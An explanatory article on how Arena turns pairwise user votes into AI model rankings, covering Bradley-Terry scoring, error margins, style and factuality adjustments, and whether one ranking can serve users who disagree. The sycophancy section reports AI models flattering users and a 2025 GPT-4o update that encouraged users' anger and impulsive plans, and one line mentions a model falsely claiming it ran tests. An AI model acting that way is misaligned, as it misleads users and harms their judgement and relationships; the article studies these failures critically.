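# Preference-based ranking of AI models and whether one metric can define model quality

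## How user votes become a ranking of models

A preference ranking orders AI models by people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, cite these rankings alongside traditional benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The largest public ranking belongs to Arena, a website where anyone can send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. Arena turns the votes into one score per model and lists the models by score.

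The site grew out of dissatisfaction with fixed benchmarks. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the method, argues that questions with a single right answer miss most of what people do in open-ended conversation, that test questions leak into training data over time, and that for many tasks nobody can establish the right answer. The site instead lets users ask their own questions and judge the responses.

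Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was later renamed LMArena, became a company in April 2025, and has been called Arena since January 2026. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast about 240,000 votes on 50 models. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November 2026 ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. Other leaderboards cover images, video, search and web development, and Arena reports more than 82 million votes in total.

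### From a prompt to a vote

The site offers no preset prompts, so users can type any request. Arena sends it to two models and shows the replies side by side, hiding the models' names until the user votes. The user picks the better reply, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting with both models until one seems better. Arena calls each comparison a battle. Chiang and colleagues preferred comparisons to absolute scores because they saw no way to get a large crowd of strangers to score answers by the same standard, whereas almost anyone can tell which of two answers they like more.

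Visitors can also chat directly with one model of their choice or compare two models by name. In 2025 LMArena left votes from those modes out of its rankings because the voters know which models they are judging. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has converted 10% of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models since March 2026, and has counted the resulting votes in its rankings since 12 May. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena estimates both biases and corrects for them when it computes the scores.

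Arena also discards some votes. When the same prompt appears very often, it keeps only a limited sample of the battles, which removes about 10% of all votes. It drops conversations in which the user tries to get a model to reveal its name, which make up a little under 4% of the total. Since September 2025, it has also dropped votes from users whose choices look statistically arbitrary.

### Which models meet

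In the original design, Chiang and colleagues chose which two models would answer partly at random, favouring pairs for which one more vote would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their tests, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate every head-to-head win rate as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. The difference was small for the scores themselves, which took 16,400 votes rather than 17,200.

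The present rule for choosing which models to show voters is looser. LMArena said in 2025 that it showed new models more often to gather data on them quickly, and top-voted models more often to give users better answers to compare. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of 30 April, gave public models an equal chance of being shown by default, with exceptions for new and leading models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a version that also covers AI agents, keeps that default but mentions only "adjustments for leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". Under either version, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it, and usually collects more.

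### From votes to scores

A plain win rate would be unfair, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one score and derives every win chance from the difference between two scores. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If models A and B have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of winning. The difference *a − b* between their scores is the natural logarithm of A's odds of winning. If A takes 64 of 100 votes against B, its odds are 64 to 36, and its lead in score is the logarithm of that ratio, 0.575. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same number to every score leaves the win probabilities unchanged. Whoever publishes the scores therefore has to choose a zero point by convention.

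Giving each model a single score relies on the strong assumption that the results of A against B and of B against C determine A's chance of beating C. We can check this against the win rates in the founding paper. GPT-4 Turbo won 68% of its battles against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which won 80% against Mistral 7B, a small open model. Adding the two log-odds, 0.75 and 1.39, gives 2.14, which corresponds to an 89% chance of GPT-4 Turbo beating Mistral 7B. It won 90% of their 144 battles. Other results are less tidy. Mistral Medium won 73% against Llama 2 13B but only 60% against the smaller Llama 2 7B, though these figures come from just 51 and 40 battles, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

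Arena finds the scores by maximum likelihood. If a trial set of scores puts A's chance against B at 64%, each vote for A has probability 0.64 and each vote for B has probability 0.36. Multiplying these probabilities over all the votes gives the probability of the whole record under the trial scores, and a computer searches for the scores that make it as large as possible. (In practice it adds logarithms, since a product of nine million fractions is too small to handle.) In the standard fit, the resulting scores make each model's expected number of wins, given the opponents it met, equal the number it actually won. This corrects for differences in opponents, so a model that faced strong ones needs fewer wins to earn the same score. A tie can count as half a win for each side.

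Arena also weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often that pair of models meets. Some pairs meet far more often than others, partly because of the sampling rule and partly because old models stop collecting votes when Arena retires them. If one pair accounts for 4% of battles and another for 1%, a vote on the common pair counts a quarter as much as a vote on the rare one. The resulting scores approximate what they would be if all pairs met equally often. The weighting makes the scores noisier, because a few votes on rare pairs carry a lot of weight. When Arena introduced its current weighting in July 2025, it reported wider margins of error and more ties. On most boards, Arena also removes the estimated effect of an answer's length and formatting, an adjustment called style control.

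### The chess scale, and why the scores are not Elo ratings

Log-odds make awkward reading, so Arena stretches them to the scale that chess players know. It multiplies each score by 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, which is about 174, and adds a constant. On the resulting scale, a model that leads another by *d* points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A model with a 15-point lead over another wins about 52% of the votes between them. That share rises to about 57% at 50 points, 64% at 100, 76% at 200 and 91% at 400. On 22 November 2026, the first-place model had 1527 points and the fifteenth had 1493, a gap that corresponds to a 55% win rate for the leader. IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B, far lower on the same board, had 1305 points, and by the formula it would still win more than one in five votes against the leader.

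News reports often call these numbers Elo scores, and early versions of the site used the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Elo updates both players' ratings after every game. Points move from the loser to the winner, and the number of points is a fixed maximum (say 32) multiplied by how unexpected the result was. Suppose two players start at 1500 and each wins once. If A wins first, A rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. A's loss in the second game is then a mild upset, so A drops 17.5 points and finishes at 1498.5. If A loses first and then wins, A finishes at 1501.5, so the order of the games alone changes A's final rating by three points.

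Giving recent games more weight makes sense in chess, because players improve and decline. A published language model usually doesn't change, so a vote from March is as informative as one from June. The Bradley-Terry fit uses all the votes at once and gives the same result whatever order they arrived in. This matters on a board where neighbours are one or two points apart, since a three-point difference caused only by vote order would be enough to swap them. Chiang and colleagues said they switched because Bradley-Terry scores are better for statistical estimation.

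### How sure the scores are

Every Arena score comes with a margin of error. Arena used to estimate it by bootstrapping, which means drawing thousands of votes at random from the record, refitting the scores, and repeating this many times to see how much they vary. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same margins with far less computation and allows for real win rates that depart somewhat from the Bradley-Terry pattern. The margin covers only random variation in the votes, so a narrow margin is not evidence that a single number describes each model well.

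A short calculation roughly reproduces the margin. If a model meets opponents of about its own strength whose scores are already known, its share of wins after *n* votes has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.5/√n. Near an even match, log-odds change four times as fast as the win share, so the standard error in log-odds is 2/√n. Multiplying by 174 converts this to Arena points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the margin for the customary 95% interval.

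IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of Arena's rankings, reports the board for 31 August to 6 September 2026, which makes a good test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, plus or minus 5, from 27,189 votes. The square root of 27,189 is about 165, so the standard error is 2/165, or 0.0121, in log-odds. That equals 2.1 points, which gives a calculated interval of plus or minus 4.1 points. The table gives the same calculation for five more models, three of them from the IT之家 report on 23–29 November, the latest board.

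| Model and board | Score | Votes | Rough margin | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 1st in September | 1507 | 27,189 | ±4.1 | ±5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 3rd in September | 1504 | 2,906 | ±12.7 | ±11 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, 10th in September | 1492 | 24,064 | ±4.4 | ±5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 1st in November | 1527 | 4,255 | ±10.5 | ±10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 2nd in November | 1520 | 28,856 | ±4.0 | ±5 |
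| Claude Opus 4.6, 7th in November | 1503 | 84,109 | ±2.4 | ±3 |

The rough rule comes within two points every time. Its estimates are a little low for models with many votes, probably because it treats the opponents' scores as known and leaves out the extra noise from weighting. They are slightly high for the two new models with few votes. Ties may explain that, since each counts as half a win, which makes the results vary less than wins and losses alone would.

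In September the leader, Claude Fable 5, stood 15 points above the tenth-placed model. With margins of 5 points on each side, that gap is very unlikely to be luck, but it is small. Claude Fable 5 would win about 52 of every hundred votes between the two. The gap between first and second was 2 points, well within the margin of error. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many. By the rough rule, establishing a 2-point lead with 95% confidence would take around 230,000 votes for each of the two models, more than eight times what the leader had.

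### Raw rank and rank spread

Arena publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is a model's place when all models are ordered by score, with no ties. The rank spread gives the best and worst ranks the model could hold given every model's margin of error. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

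On the late-November board, Gemini 4 Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537. No other model in the top ten has an interval entirely above that, so its best rank is 1. Three others have intervals that extend above 1517 (Gemini 4 Argon to 1525, Gemini 4 Neon to 1520 and Meta's Muse Wonder to 1518), so its worst rank is 4 on these rounded figures. Rank spreads are much wider further down the board, where scores are closer together. In a table Arena published in mid-November, the model in 24th place had 3,995 votes and a rank spread of 9 to 50.

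Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap, even if their score intervals don't. In the same mid-November table, from the week IT之家 reported Gemini 4 Carbon's debut at the top, the leader had a spread of 1 to 3 and Claude Opus 5.5, in fourth place, had a spread of 3 to 10. They count as tied because both spreads include third place, although the leader's score interval began at 1516 and Opus 5.5's ended at 1513.

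Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is a cautious way to test whether their scores differ. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527 ± 10 and Muse Wonder 1512 ± 6, so their intervals overlapped by a point. But two independent errors are seldom both large and in the wrong direction, so the margin on the difference between the scores is only about 12 points (the square root of 10² + 6²). The gap was 15 points, so a direct comparison of the two would put Carbon ahead. Caution still makes sense because a rank depends on every score at once, and among hundreds of comparisons some will look decisive by luck. Chiang and colleagues therefore calculated wider intervals meant to hold for all models simultaneously. With these intervals and 213,576 votes, they could place GPT-4 Turbo first and an earlier GPT-4 second, but Google's Gemini Pro only somewhere between 6th and 18th.

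A model's rank can also change when its score barely does. Claude Fable 5 ranked first in early September with 1507 points. By late November it had dropped to sixth because newer models scored higher. Its own score was 1504, a change within its margin of error.

This arithmetic doesn't establish what the score measures, or whether the top-ranked model is the best one and in what sense. In slides on the project, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". IT之家 is more modest, noting with its weekly tables that the rankings reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability. Arena's own boards also have different leaders. Gemini 4 Carbon, first for text in late November, was fourth for web development, where Claude Fable 5.2 led by 53 points. On the text board, Fable 5.2 was eighth, at a slightly different setting.

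## What a user's vote measures and what it misses

The question of what an Arena score measures concerns construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the quality people use it to judge. A good bathroom scale measures weight accurately, but repeated weighings don't make it a good measure of fitness.

A vote for an answer could mean that the voter liked it when voting, that it served the purpose behind the question, that it was correct, or that it left the voter better off in the long run. Suppose a shopkeeper plans to take 20% off her coats and then a further 15% off the reduced price, and asks two models what total discount to put on the sign. One replies with a heading, three bullet points and "35% off" in bold. The other replies in one line that the discount is 32%, because 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. The second reply is correct, but she may prefer the first because it looks thorough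 and matches what she gets by adding the two discounts. Her vote for it would show which reply she liked, but would mislead anyone who took it as evidence that the answer was correct, served her purpose or left her better off, because customers would get a smaller discount at the till than the one on the sign.

An answer can also be correct without serving the user's purpose, or serve that purpose without helping her later. "Less than 35%" would be correct but useless for the shopkeeper's sign. "32%" alone would be enough for the sign, but she would have to ask again at the next sale, whereas the multiplication shows her how to work it out herself. If she checks the calculation before voting, she will probably choose the plain answer, and her vote will reflect accuracy as well as liking. What a vote measures therefore depends on what the voter knows and checks, which the vote doesn't record.

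### The case for votes

One argument for votes is that the prompts come from people who want something rather than from an examiner. A developer can't train a model on a question nobody has typed yet. The prompts are also varied. When Chiang and colleagues grouped them by topic with a clustering program, they got 600 clusters, from poetry and pet care to database queries, and the largest held only 1% of the prompts.

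Prompts from real users may not represent all the ways people use AI. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and warned that a chat website may not reflect how businesses or specialists use AI. Conversations in their data averaged 1.3 turns, so a typical vote judged a first reply. In November 2025 Arena classed only 5.5% of prompts as expert-level. Votes from converted direct chats have since shifted the mix somewhat toward longer requests, harder requests and coding.

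Prompts also have to be hard enough for better models to answer them better. Chiang and colleagues tested this by drawing 30 prompts from each of several topics and having GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% on film recommendations. On easy requests like the latter, there was little difference in ability for a vote to detect. (GPT-4 Turbo was judging a close relative, which may have inflated GPT-4's figures. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.)

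Votes also don't require an answer key. Nobody can write the correct condolence letter in advance, but the sender can tell which of two drafts is better. The case for votes is strongest for requests like this, where users know best what they wanted, and weaker for questions of fact, because people often ask about things they don't know.

The remaining premise is that votes pick up qualities no fixed test captures, such as tone, clarity, or a good guess at what the user meant by a vague request. Arena's *FAQ* similarly appeals to "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion". There is evidence that votes reflect more than charm. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) applied an economist's model of consumer demand to Arena's comparisons and found that the quality users perceive is strongly associated with benchmark performance and reasoning ability,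 and that users' tastes differ mainly over style.

Given these premises, votes are close to direct evidence that users like one model's answers more than another's, and decent evidence that the answers served their purposes. If satisfaction is the ultimate metric, as the project's slides state, little more evidence is needed. A reader who uses the ranking to judge which model is more often right also needs a reason to think that voters notice errors.

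### Crowd votes against expert judgments

Chiang and colleagues compared users' votes with expert judgments in 2024. They randomly selected 160 battles of GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B and against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and gave the prompts and anonymized answers to Berkeley graduate students, who served as the experts. The experts spent three to five minutes on each battle, checking facts with search engines and other outside sources. Their choices matched the users' votes in 73% to 83% of cases, while two experts agreed with each other in 79% of cases for one pairing of models and 90% for the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed the lower agreement between users and experts mostly to users who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

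Those agreement rates need a baseline, because GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponent in both pairings. Two judges who usually favour it will often agree even if they judge by completely different criteria. Users chose it over Llama 2 13B in 81.2% of the battles, and one expert did so in 89.4%. If they had decided independently at those rates, they would have agreed in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6% of battles. The table repeats this calculation for every pair of judges, excluding ties.

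| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Users and expert 1 | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Users and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Users and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Users and expert 2 | 83.1% | 70.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 75.6% |

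With samples this small, each agreement rate could be off by several points. Even so, users' agreement with the experts exceeds chance by 12 points at best, and in one row it doesn't exceed chance at all. The experts' agreement with each other on the GPT-3.5 battles is not much better. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no single right answer, where either reply is defensible.

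A ranking depends on totals, so it can stay the same despite a good deal of disagreement over single battles. Users and experts agreed that GPT-4 Turbo was the better model in both pairings, but they differed on the size of its lead. Against Llama 2 13B, the users' 81% win rate for GPT-4 Turbo corresponds to a lead of about 254 Arena points, and the two experts' 87% and 89% correspond to leads of 329 and 370. Random mistakes would have this effect, because they pull every win rate towards one half, which shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order.

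Mistakes that favour a particular kind of answer are more serious, because they can move one model above another in the ranking. The 2024 test could hardly have detected such an effect, since its models were hundreds of points apart. At the top of the leaderboard, where the gaps are a few points, even a slight bias shared among voters can decide the order.

### Taking style out of the score

An obvious candidate for such a bias is a taste for long, well-formatted answers. Arena's correction for it, style control, comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post by the research group that then ran the site. Users had been asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS answered by adding four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model: length, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. With style control, the log-odds that A beats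 B become

*a* − *b* + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄

where each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each *g* is a coefficient for how much voters reward that feature. The computer estimates the coefficients and the models' scores together, from the same votes. A model's score then reflects how well it would do against opponents whose answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its own.

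LMSYS calculates each *z* by dividing the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then rescaling the result so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes a difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) count for more between short answers than between long ones. The division gives 20/60, or 0.33, for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but 20/1020, or 0.02, for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

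Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling sets the standard deviation of each feature to one, as is usual, then an answer that is one standard deviation longer gains 43 Arena points, enough to win 56% of votes between two otherwise equal models. A model that wins 57% of its battles against a rival leads by 49 points. If its answers were one standard deviation longer than the rival's, style control would cut that lead to 6 points. When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists tend to be long and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length.

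The next table gives the ranks of six models before and after the correction. Models with overlapping margins share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

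Before the correction for style, two small models tied for sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best model, but afterwards they ranked well below it. On hard prompts alone, the correction moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh. The top model kept its place on both leaderboards, so style did not fully explain the rankings.

In April 2025 Arena tried adding two factors to the style adjustment: the number of emojis in an answer and the answer's sentiment, which a Google model graded from very negative to very positive. The ranking code Arena published in December 2025 still includes the style adjustment. For search, however, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model as the default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently.

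LMSYS acknowledged the main weakness of its analysis, which is that the data are observational and longer answers may also have more substance. A model that explains its reasoning on a hard problem writes more and may also be right more often. The regression would then attribute to length some of the votes that users cast because of the reasoning. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials to separate the two effects.

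A more basic objection is that style is part of quality. A clear layout helps a reader find the point, and tone matters most in a condolence letter. On this view, style control removes something users were right to reward, and choosing which features the regression removes is a value judgment. Leaving the votes uncorrected is also a value judgment, because the uncorrected score gives length whatever weight voters gave it, while the corrected score gives it none. The votes can't be used to determine which weight is right. LMSYS published both rankings. A company whose software will reformat every answer has reason to prefer the corrected one, and someone choosing a chatbot to talk to may well prefer the uncorrected one.

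Arena wrote in 2026 that rewarding style is not a mistake, and that the deeper worry is a stylish answer whose polish hides its errors. Style control can't separate the two cases, because it treats a list that makes a recipe easier to follow the same as one that makes three false claims look authoritative. In the shopkeeper's case, it would reduce the long answer's advantage but would not detect that 35% is wrong.

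### Adding accuracy to the score

On 14 July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking for its text and search boards that accounts for factual errors. Arena takes a random sample of battles, splits each answer into single claims, and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and checkable on the web. A claim about a president's age qualifies, but not one about the quality of a president's work. AI agents then search the web for evidence and give each claim a probability of being true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of carefully verified claims. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.

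Some answers make no checkable claims. If only one answer in a battle makes such claims, it ties on factuality when they are true overall and loses when they are false overall. If neither answer makes any, Arena leaves the battle out of the factuality part but still counts the user's vote. A model therefore cannot lose on factuality by refusing to answer, so Arena relies on the votes to punish refusals.

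The combined score comes from a single Bradley-Terry fit to both kinds of result, with a weight of 75% on votes and 25% on factuality. For two models that meet only each other, the arithmetic is simple:

blended win share = 0.75 × share of votes + 0.25 × share on factuality

A model that takes 57% of the votes but only 45% on factuality ends with a combined score of 54%, and its lead drops from 49 points to 28. Even with factuality weighted at a quarter, a 44% share on factuality would cancel a 52% share of the votes under this formula. September's leader could expect about that share of the votes against the tenth-placed model.

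For the launch, Arena labelled more than two million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. On the text board, 87% of claims were true, and answers averaged five claims each, of which 0.65 were false. If errors were independent, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in hard topics, which would leave more answers free of them. Claims about law and government were the least accurate.

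Arena reported that as the weight on factuality increased, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose in the ranking or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or held steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply, and most open models declined. Newer versions were not always more accurate. The Gemini 2.5 series was still Google's most factual, and the Grok 4.1 models were much less accurate than the earlier Grok 4 release from July. Over the same period, users' preference scores rose for nearly every developer.

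Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality. This is the largest check so far on whether votes track accuracy, and it suggests that knowing which of two models has the higher Arena score gives little help in guessing which makes fewer false claims. The audit covers only claims that somebody can look up. It leaves out other errors that a user may notice at once, such as a program that crashes or a plan that fails.

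The audit averages over claims, so nine trivial truths can outweigh one dangerous error, and a wrong dose counts no more than a wrong publication date. It also misses false statements about the conversation itself, such as a model's report that it ran tests when it ran none. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, a help page from July 2026, calls the checking "very pedantic" and gives this as a reason for keeping the weight at 25%. The checking also requires up-to-date sources. The page's example of incorrect information is that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall, but that figure has been correct since the tower gained a new antenna in 2022.

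### Answers that please and don't help

An answer can also do harm without making a claim that anyone could check. For example, someone who describes a quarrel and asks who was in the wrong may get a flattering answer and like it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model flatters users or agrees with them too much.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran two experiments on the effects of sycophantic AI with 1,604 people. The journal version (2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. Before the experiments, the researchers measured how common sycophancy is. They tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing posts where the community had decided that they had. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

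In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from that forum. Each read either a reply that endorsed their conduct or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the live experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set to be flattering or critical. The flattering version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales, and the table gives the estimated effect of flattery in points.

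| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the reply | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

In all three, people rated the flattering replies higher and were afterwards more sure of themselves and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more, were more inclined to consult it again, and often described it as objective, fair or honest. In their messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

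Style control would not remove this effect, because two answers can have the same length and number of bullet points and still take opposite sides in a quarrel. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the content of the reply changed their minds.

The experiments did not directly test Arena votes. Each participant rated one kind of reply on its own, whereas an Arena voter sees two together, and flattery might be easier to spot next to frank criticism. There was also no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the preference may therefore be dislike of being told off. The claim that flattery served people worse is best supported for the imagined disputes, where a crowd had already judged the person at fault. In the live chats, nobody outside the conflict had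 heard both sides, and some participants may have been right not to apologize. The study also measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not follow what happened to the relationships. All the participants were in the United States. Still, participants rated agreeable advice more highly in every version, and a vote cast straight after the answer can't reflect later consequences.

OpenAI ran into the same problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version had flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the fault to the reward signals used in training, which push a model towards the kinds of answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons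 in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's tests before release had the same flaw. It tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their usage and their choices between answers shown side by side, which is close to what Arena collects. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

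User feedback also helped OpenAI find the problem. The company monitored early usage, feedback and its own internal signals after the release, and within two days the problem was clear. It still considers user ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it has committed to blocking a release over doubts about a model's behaviour, even when the user tests look good.

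## Whether one ranking can represent users who disagree

Even if every voter checked the facts, resisted flattery and picked the answer that served them best, their votes would still conflict, because people want different things from a model. Some want short replies, for example, while others want thorough ones.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent such differences, because it gives one model the same chance of beating another no matter who is voting. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, call this the main conceptual flaw in Arena's approach, since it treats all votes as coming from one "average" person. A 64% win rate for A over B could mean that every voter prefers A's answers about two times in three, or that 64% of voters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. A leads by 100 points either way. In the first case A is a sensible choice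 for everyone, but in the second, 36% of voters would be better off choosing B, the lower-ranked model.

### What the scores do with conflicting votes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied how developers train chatbots on human judgments, which also involves the Bradley-Terry formula. They proved that when voters disagree, a single set of Bradley-Terry scores ranks the options by Borda count, provided that votes are unlimited and every pair is compared equally often. Borda count is a voting rule that orders options by how many others they beat, averaged over all voters. For an AI model, this is the average share of votes it wins against each of the other models.

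The fit matches each model's expected wins to its actual wins. If all models face the same opponents equally often, a model with a higher score always has more expected wins, so it must also have won more votes. Arena's weighting imitates equal pairing, so this result should hold at least roughly for its rankings.

Suppose 60% of voters rank three models A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

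| Model | Votes won against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The Borda count ranks B first, although 60% of voters prefer A to B, because it favours options that few people rank low. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these results also puts B ahead, by about 53 points, and predicts that B will win 58% of its battles with A, but B wins only 40%. The order is still defensible, because B is everyone's first or second choice while A is the last choice of 40% of voters.

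A ranking based on votes can't take into account how much a choice matters to each voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Richer students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but for poorer students the information may decide whether they can afford to go. If 80% of users are well off, four votes in five go against mentioning the grant. If the mention reduces a richer student's benefit by 1 unit and raises a poorer student's by 50, the average effect is a gain of 9.2 (0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1). If it raises the poorer student's benefit by only 2 units, the average effect is a loss of 0.4, even though the votes are the same.

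Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options correctly by average benefit from pairwise votes, however many votes there are. The votes do give the right order if people's opinions of each option vary around its average independently and in the same way for every option. That condition is plausible when people differ mostly by chance, but not when a few people badly need a particular answer.

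### Two populations with identical results

Haghtalab and colleagues show with six models, A to F, that populations with different preferences can also produce the same head-to-head results. In a polarized population, 60% of users rank the models from A down to F and 40% rank them in reverse. In a mixed population, a tenth of the users hold each of ten different orders, such as A-B-C-F-D-E and C-B-D-F-E-A. For every pair of models, 60% of users in each population prefer the one whose letter comes earlier in the alphabet.

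| Model | Average share of votes, both populations | Polarized users who like it best | Mixed users who like it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| B | 56% | 0% | 30% |
| C | 52% | 0% | 20% |
| D | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| E | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| F | 40% | 40% | 0% |

A method that uses only the head-to-head totals must give both populations the same ranking, and Bradley-Terry ranks the models from A to F. Suppose users try the top three and keep the one they like most. All the mixed users find their favourite, but 40% of the polarized users try only the three models they like least and miss their favourite, F. F's share of the votes is 40% in both populations, even though the mixed users all rank it fourth.

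Several votes from the same person would reveal the difference. A polarized user who prefers A to B always prefers E to F, whereas a mixed user chooses A and E, or B and F, only 40% of the time. Arena's scores lose this information because they treat each vote separately. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical overview of training on preferences, cites a proof that pairwise votes alone cannot identify the types of voter behind them. Identifying those types would require people to rank three or more answers.

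### Making room for large minorities

As a remedy, Haghtalab and colleagues borrow a condition called local stability from the theory of committee elections. A list of *k* models is locally stable if, for any model left off the list, at most 1/*k* of users prefer it to every model on the list. The reasoning is that when *k* places must serve all users, a group larger than 1/*k* of them has a fair claim to one. A ranking is locally stable if its top *k* models are locally stable for every *k*.

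The list A, B, C fails for the polarized users because 40% of them prefer F to all three, which exceeds the limit of a third. Moving F to second place makes the whole ranking stable, since everyone's favourite is then in the top two.

Their method for finding such rankings works in rounds. Each round starts with the users who are not yet satisfied, adds the group of models that leaves the fewest of them unsatisfied, and sets aside the users it has satisfied. A user counts as satisfied if they like their favorite model in the new group at least as much as their favorite in a randomly drawn rival group in at least roughly a quarter of draws. Users who already have a model they like therefore don't influence later places in the ranking. One version builds separate lists of 1, 2, 4, 8 models and so on, then joins them into a ranking without repeats. A simpler version adds one model per round.

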